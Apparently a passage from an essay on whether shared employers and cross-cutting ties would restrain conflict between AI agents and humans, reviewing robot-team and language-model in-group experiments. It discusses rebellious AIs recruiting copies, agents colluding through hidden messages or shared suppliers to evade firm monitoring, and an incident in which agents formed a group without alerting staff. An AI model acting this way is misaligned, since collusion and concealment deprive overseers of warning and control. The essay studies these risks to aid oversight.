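A rebel leader runs the risk that a recruit will inform on him. The same risk could protect humans from a rebellious AI, provided that AIs differed from one another. Suppose a rebellious AI approaches 50 others, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none reports it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

If all 50 are copies of one model and always react in the same way, the chance that none of them reports is 95%. This is an extreme case, because copies with different instructions and information can behave differently. But the more alike the copies are, the more their joint behaviour depends on a single disposition, so 400 AIs may provide much less protection than 400 people.

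Kokotajlo told the podcast interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their one to three best models, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. But under CC and CF, every copy would count as a separate member of its firm.

Copies of a model in rival firms could make conflict between the firms less likely but conflict with humans easier to organise. The Mundurucú, whose male relatives were scattered across their villages, kept peace among themselves but fought outsiders. A model that worked for both banks would have the same effect if its copies treated each other as kin. The banks' AIs would have a reason not to harm each other and a connection that no human employee shared. Whether copies would favour one another is uncertain, and the reply about von Neumann suggests they might not.

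Goldstein proposes a wide range of architectures, or basic designs, so that AIs would think differently from one another and find it harder to coordinate. He also recommends making AIs more like humans so that the two could understand each other. These aims may conflict, since AIs that all reasoned like people would also reason more like one another.

Fast communication would remove another of the rebel's problems, but firms control many of the channels their AIs use. A bank can stop its agents from contacting a competitor's, much as a government can watch the roads between rebel villages. The agents might get around this with hidden messages, or through a shared customer or supplier whose systems exchange data with both banks.

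A reply to the essay on mutually misaligned AIs describes a stricter arrangement, in which an AI handles each request separately, without knowing who sent it, and then forgets it. It might evaluate a patient's treatment and then the stability of a building. Such a system would find it very hard to conspire, but it could not form lasting ties because it would not remember its colleagues or its employer. AI agents that work on long projects need some record of what they have done, and that record makes both loyalty and conspiracy more feasible.

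### When firms and states need fewer people

The argument that overlapping memberships dampen conflict also assumes that people remain inside the firms and states that use AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could stop being true without any rebellion by AI systems. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and their spending guides what firms produce. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and police, and soldiers and police can refuse orders.

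Those soldiers and police are often under cross-pressure. An officer told to fire on a crowd may have relatives in it, and a government that needs the officer has to take this into account. If AIs replaced the officer, the government could ignore the crowd more safely. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and so become less responsive to what their citizens want.

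The competition that is supposed to keep firms' AIs divided also drives this process. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to a rival that lets AIs decide faster. The two banks could therefore remain fierce competitors, with their AIs on opposite sides, while both dismiss most of their staff.

The index can miss this change. Suppose each of the two firms keeps its 200 AIs but cuts its human workforce from 300 to 30. Most humans then share no employer with any AI, but among the remaining 460 workers the human–AI line still crosses employment perfectly, and CC is 1. If the 540 people who lost their jobs count as a third group, CC for the whole population falls to 0.12.

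Mass layoffs could also make the division between humans and AIs more salient. Goldstein warns that leaders might blame AIs for economic problems, as governments have blamed unpopular minorities. An unemployed clerk has little reason to care which bank an AI works for, and a politician could appeal to former staff of different banks at once.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in Kulveit and colleagues' account and in a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress slowed, or voters limited how far firms could automate, people might keep enough jobs and public offices to preserve the ties. Kulveit and colleagues propose watching for the change by measuring AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs mostly make.

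## Experiments on mixed groups of people and AI systems

The argument about the two banks assumes that the staff and AI agents of one bank would side with each other against those of the other. Psychologists have tested whether people would do this by putting people and robots on competing teams. Experiments with language models, the technology behind today's AI agents, are newer and have tested only parts of the assumption.

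### Robot teammates and human opponents

In Fraune's *Our Robots, Our Team* (2020), 81 students at New Mexico State University played in teams of two people and two robots against teams with the same make-up. The division between people and robots therefore cut completely across the division between teams, as religion cuts across class in Town B.

The teams guessed the prices of items such as watches and couches. After each round, one member of the winning team set the volume of a noise blast for each of the eight players, between 80 and 135 decibels. No two players could get the same volume. Fraune told the students that the robots heard much as people do and found the noise about as unpleasant. In reality, a computer simulated the other players' moves, and nobody heard anything above 100 decibels.

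Students gave softer blasts to teammates than to opponents, and softer blasts to people than to robots. Being on the same team made the larger difference. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.59 for team and 0.18 for whether the target was a person or a robot. Robot teammates got softer blasts than human opponents, but louder ones than human teammates.

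The students also rated the players on scales from 1 to 7.

| Player | Feeling of being a group with them | Liking | Capacity for pain, pleasure and other feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teammates | 5.41 | 6.20 | 5.66 |
| Robot teammates | 4.49 | 5.64 | 3.67 |
| Human opponents | 3.73 | 5.57 | 5.46 |
| Robot opponents | 3.59 | 5.32 | 3.92 |

Students felt more like a group with robot teammates than with human opponents, but liked the two about equally. They thought robots had much less capacity for feelings in general than people, yet rated the noise as about equally painful for both. The findings therefore don't support the conclusion that students hurt people to protect machines they believed felt nothing.

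The ratings in the first column resemble a pattern psychologists have proposed for crossed categories among people, in which the second division matters only within one's own side. The difference between people and robots was 0.92 points among teammates and 0.14 among opponents.

The ratings also allow a rough comparison of crossing and coinciding divisions. If all the people had been on one team and all the robots on the other, the gap between their ratings would have been 5.41 − 3.59 = 1.82 points. With mixed teams, people averaged 4.57 and robots 4.04, a gap of 0.53. This comparison assumes that students would give the same ratings in both arrangements. Fraune did not run a contest of people against robots, and such a contest might have made the students more hostile to robot opponents than they were here.

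The type of robot made no detectable difference to students' preference for sparing robot teammates over human opponents. Some students played with Nao robots, which have a head, arms and legs and greeted them in English. Others played with disc-shaped robots that beeped and had the same body as a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Students felt less positive emotion towards disc-shaped teammates than towards human opponents (3.05 against 3.84), which suggests that loyalty to a teammate does not require much warmth.

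Students who felt more like a group with their teammates gave them softer blasts. There was no such relationship for opponents. This suggests that attachment to their own side influenced the students more than dislike of the other side.

Fraune was repeating earlier findings, including an experiment with 102 participants in which people made up a minority, half or a majority of their own team. In all three arrangements, participants preferred robot teammates to human opponents. This preference is therefore fairly well established for short contests between strangers. But the contest between the teams did not set people's interests against those of robots. The students might have chosen differently in a dispute over what robots are allowed to do.

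### Enjoying the other side's losses

De Jong, Hortensius and colleagues found in *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* (2021) that team membership can also determine whose successes people enjoy. Schadenfreude is pleasure at someone else's misfortune. British participants played an online reaction-time game in pairs, and after each round they rated how good and how bad each player's result made them feel, on scales from 0 to 1. In one experiment, 87 people played with Cozmo, a small machine-like robot, and in another, 93 played with Nao.

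In the Cozmo experiment, participants felt 0.38 points less good about an opponent's win than about their own, whether the opponent was a human or a robot. They felt 0.35 points better about a human opponent's loss than about their own, and 0.34 points better about a robot opponent's loss. With Nao, the difference was 0.42 for both. Participants' feelings about teammates, human or robot, were close to their feelings about themselves.

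The students in Fraune's study, by contrast, treated human teammates better than robot ones. De Jong and colleagues measured feelings instead of conduct, and their participants saw the robots only on a screen. Their results may also be weaker evidence of empathy than they seem, because teammates won and lost together, and someone who felt good about a robot teammate's win could simply have been pleased about their own. However, participants who identified more strongly with their team took more pleasure in the other team's losses, which suggests that the score was not the only influence on their feelings.

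Each participant played with one other supposed person and two robots, and teamed up with each of them in turn for a block of ten rounds. This rotation matters more for Coser's thesis than for the original study, because a robot could be an opponent in one block and a partner in the next, much as Coser expected allies to change from quarrel to quarrel. In two of the three blocks, a person and a robot faced another person and robot. In the other, two people faced two robots.

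In the last arrangement, all the people are on one team and all the robots on the other, as in Town A. The published averages for robot opponents combine this arrangement with the mixed one. Since the data are public, researchers could check whether people enjoyed a robot's loss more when the game set people against robots than when the teams were mixed. This would be a small but direct test of whether cross-cutting ties help.

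### When a player carries an AI label

Robots in a guessing game are a poor stand-in for AI agents that negotiate and make decisions. Two experiments from 2026 come closer, although neither used a language model.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports the larger experiment. It analysed 2,234 Americans who bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Each person played for themselves, and any two could make a deal that left the third with nothing. Players saw each opponent labelled as human or AI, but all of them were human, so any difference in how they fared came from the labels and not from how an AI bargains.

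The table shows results for groups with both labels. The offers are from players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind.

| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Average points in an opening offer | 3.33 | 2.39 |
| Share of rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| Average earnings over all rounds | £0.879 | £0.725 |

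Labeling a player as an AI reduced their earnings by about 18%. Smaller shares accounted for 71% of the loss, and exclusion from deals accounted for the rest. The gap appeared even in deals that all three players accepted, and it showed no clear sign of shrinking over ten rounds with the same partners. It was nearly twice as large in groups where two players were labeled human as in groups where two were labeled AI.

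Some participants read that the AIs were acting on behalf of a person. This gave each AI a tie to a human being, and taking money from the AI meant taking it from that person. Yet the gap was £0.148 a round, compared with £0.160 when the AIs were supposedly independent, and the difference was not statistically significant. A tie to a stranger evidently gave an AI little protection. An AI that worked for the participant's own employer might have done better, but the experiment had no teams and so could not test this.

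In the other experiment, participants had a common project. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) placed 236 participants in groups of three people and one simple computer program, which they labelled as either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, every member had 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four members.

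The label made no detectable difference, and a statistical test ruled out an effect on contributions of more than 5 tokens in either direction. People mainly responded to how much the group had contributed in the previous round. In a later game with a single partner from the same group, they cooperated about as often regardless of the program's label.

The rules of the first game help explain this. Each token in the pot paid 0.375 tokens to every member, so a person could give the AI less only by giving the two human teammates less as well. Members saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the AI had contributed. A firm can work in a similar way, since sabotage that harms its AI systems may also cost its staff their bonuses. But people who cannot single out an AI may still feel no loyalty towards it.

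The two experiments differed in too many other ways to show that a common project removes the penalty that Godazgar and colleagues found. One let players see and choose their partners, while the other hid how each individual behaved. Neither had a rival team, so neither could test whether people would prefer an AI colleague to a human competitor.

### Language models dividing points

Testing the other half of the assumption requires AI systems as subjects. Wang, Gu and colleagues adapted a classic experiment in which people favour their own group even when the grouping is meaningless (*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, 2026). They created 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. Each agent played a student and divided points between two others, knowing only which group each of them belonged to.

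An agent chose one of 13 columns. In one version, column 1 gave 18 points to a member of the agent's own group and 6 to an outsider, while column 7 gave 12 to each. Columns below 7 therefore favoured the agent's own group. The other versions changed how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

| What the outsider lost | Average column when the other group was AI | Average column when the other group was human |
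|---|---|---|
| About twice the insider's gain | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| About the same as the insider's gain | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half the insider's gain | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both groups consisted of agents, the agents favoured their own group, even when this reduced the total number of points, although the bias was then weaker. When Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the bias disappeared. The averages were then close to 7 and no different from those for two recipients in the same group.

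In the human condition, every member of the agent's group was an AI and every outsider was a person, so the two divisions coincided completely. The agent's choices were fairest in this condition, which is nearly the reverse of what Coser's thesis would predict, since it treats coinciding divisions as the most dangerous arrangement. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned a norm about how to treat people, which would restrain it even without any ties to them.

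The finding may not extend beyond this model, because all 64 agents were copies of it. The experiment is closer to asking one subject the same questions many times than to asking 64 subjects. The points were also worth nothing, and the agents had no goals that conflicted with human interests.

### Following a wrong majority

A study with more varied subjects found that models do distinguish between AIs and people. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models with downloadable weights nine sets of questions, ranging from line-length comparisons to science and logic puzzles. Before answering, a model saw the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Soffer and colleagues measured conformity, or how often the model switched from the answer it gave when alone to the majority's.

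Conformity was 13.3% when participants had no group labels. The table shows how it changed under three kinds of label. The colour groups were arbitrary. The outsiders in the comparison of model families were always GPT models.

| Division | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
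| Blue or green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

An AI label made a wrong majority more persuasive. A human label made no significant difference, whereas models clearly resisted majorities from the other colour group or from GPT. Training that rewards deference to people may explain why models did not show the same resistance to human majorities. Models may also have treated participants without labels as human, in which case the human label added no information.

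In the first two rows, models were more willing to follow other AIs when the contrast was with humans, but less willing to follow AIs from another developer when the contrast was with GPT. A GPT model could thus count as a fellow AI or as an outsider, depending on which division the instructions mentioned. This suggests that, for AI systems too, the lines of conflict discussed in the previous section depend on salience as well as structure. But no model had to face both divisions at once, for example by choosing between a human from its own firm and an AI from a competitor.

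Soffer and colleagues then added one participant who gave the correct answer. Among people, a single such ally greatly reduces conformity. Among the models, an ally from the same group as the majority made little difference, while an ally from the opposite group strengthened the majority's influence. Averaged over the three divisions, conformity to a model's own group rose from 16.7% with no ally to 21.4% when the ally came from the opposite group.

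This would be a problem for go-betweens, because it suggests that a warning from outside its group could push a model closer to its own side. But the effect was smallest for the division between AIs and humans, and it disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Reasoning also halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, to 6.7%, and removed most other group effects. Small differences remained between the colour groups, and an ally from a model's own group still helped it resist a wrong majority of outsiders.

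Many AI agents now reason before they act, so the results with reasoning are probably the better guide to their behavior. Firms that want to save money may still use smaller models that answer immediately. Adopting other people's wrong answers is quite different from joining them in an attack. The experiment measured whose answers a model adopts, which could affect whether it joins a conflict but would not be the only factor.

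### The missing experiment

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the division between groups was also the division between humans and AI. Soffer and colleagues tested their divisions one at a time. A search of recent research papers found no study of language models, either as the subjects or as people's teammates, in which a shared team or employer cut across the human–AI division.

An experiment could start with two rival firms, each with four people and four AI agents who work together for several weeks. In a comparison pair, one firm would have eight people and the other eight agents. Researchers would assign participants to firms at random, and both pairs would do the same work for the same rewards. Everyone would then divide money between other participants. The most informative cases would be a person choosing between an AI colleague and a human at the rival firm, and an agent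 choosing between a human colleague and an AI at the rival firm.

These choices would show whether a shared employer can matter more than the human–AI divide while the firms are competing. Testing Coser's thesis also requires a conflict between humans and AIs. The researchers could propose a rule that benefits every agent in both firms at the expense of every person, and let the agents discuss it among themselves. They would record how many agents supported it and whether any told their human colleagues what the others were planning. If crossing memberships dampen conflict, the rule should get less support in the mixed firms than in the separated ones.

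The agents would need to remember their colleagues from one task to the next. They should also run on many different models, and the analysis should count each model, rather than each copy, as one observation.

If well-trained models treated people fairly in every arrangement, as GPT-4o mini did, shared employment would have no bias to reduce, and researchers could not learn whether it would restrain a misaligned AI. They could address this by using a closed simulation that includes models deliberately trained to favour other AIs. They would also have to consider whether the agents behaved better because they recognised the situation as a test.

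### The Hugging Face incident

Soffer and colleagues mention the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as a reason for studying conformity. In that incident, agents run by a single firm formed their own group, and investigators found no agent that had alerted the firm's staff.

The incident shows that all the agents in a group can fail to warn the people they work with, even when they share an employer. A single case is not enough to estimate how often this would happen, and agents in a test setting may have had few of the ties to human colleagues that are supposed to produce loyalty. The incident also did not test the effect of competition between firms, because all the agents belonged to one firm and none had to side with a competitor's AI to join the group.
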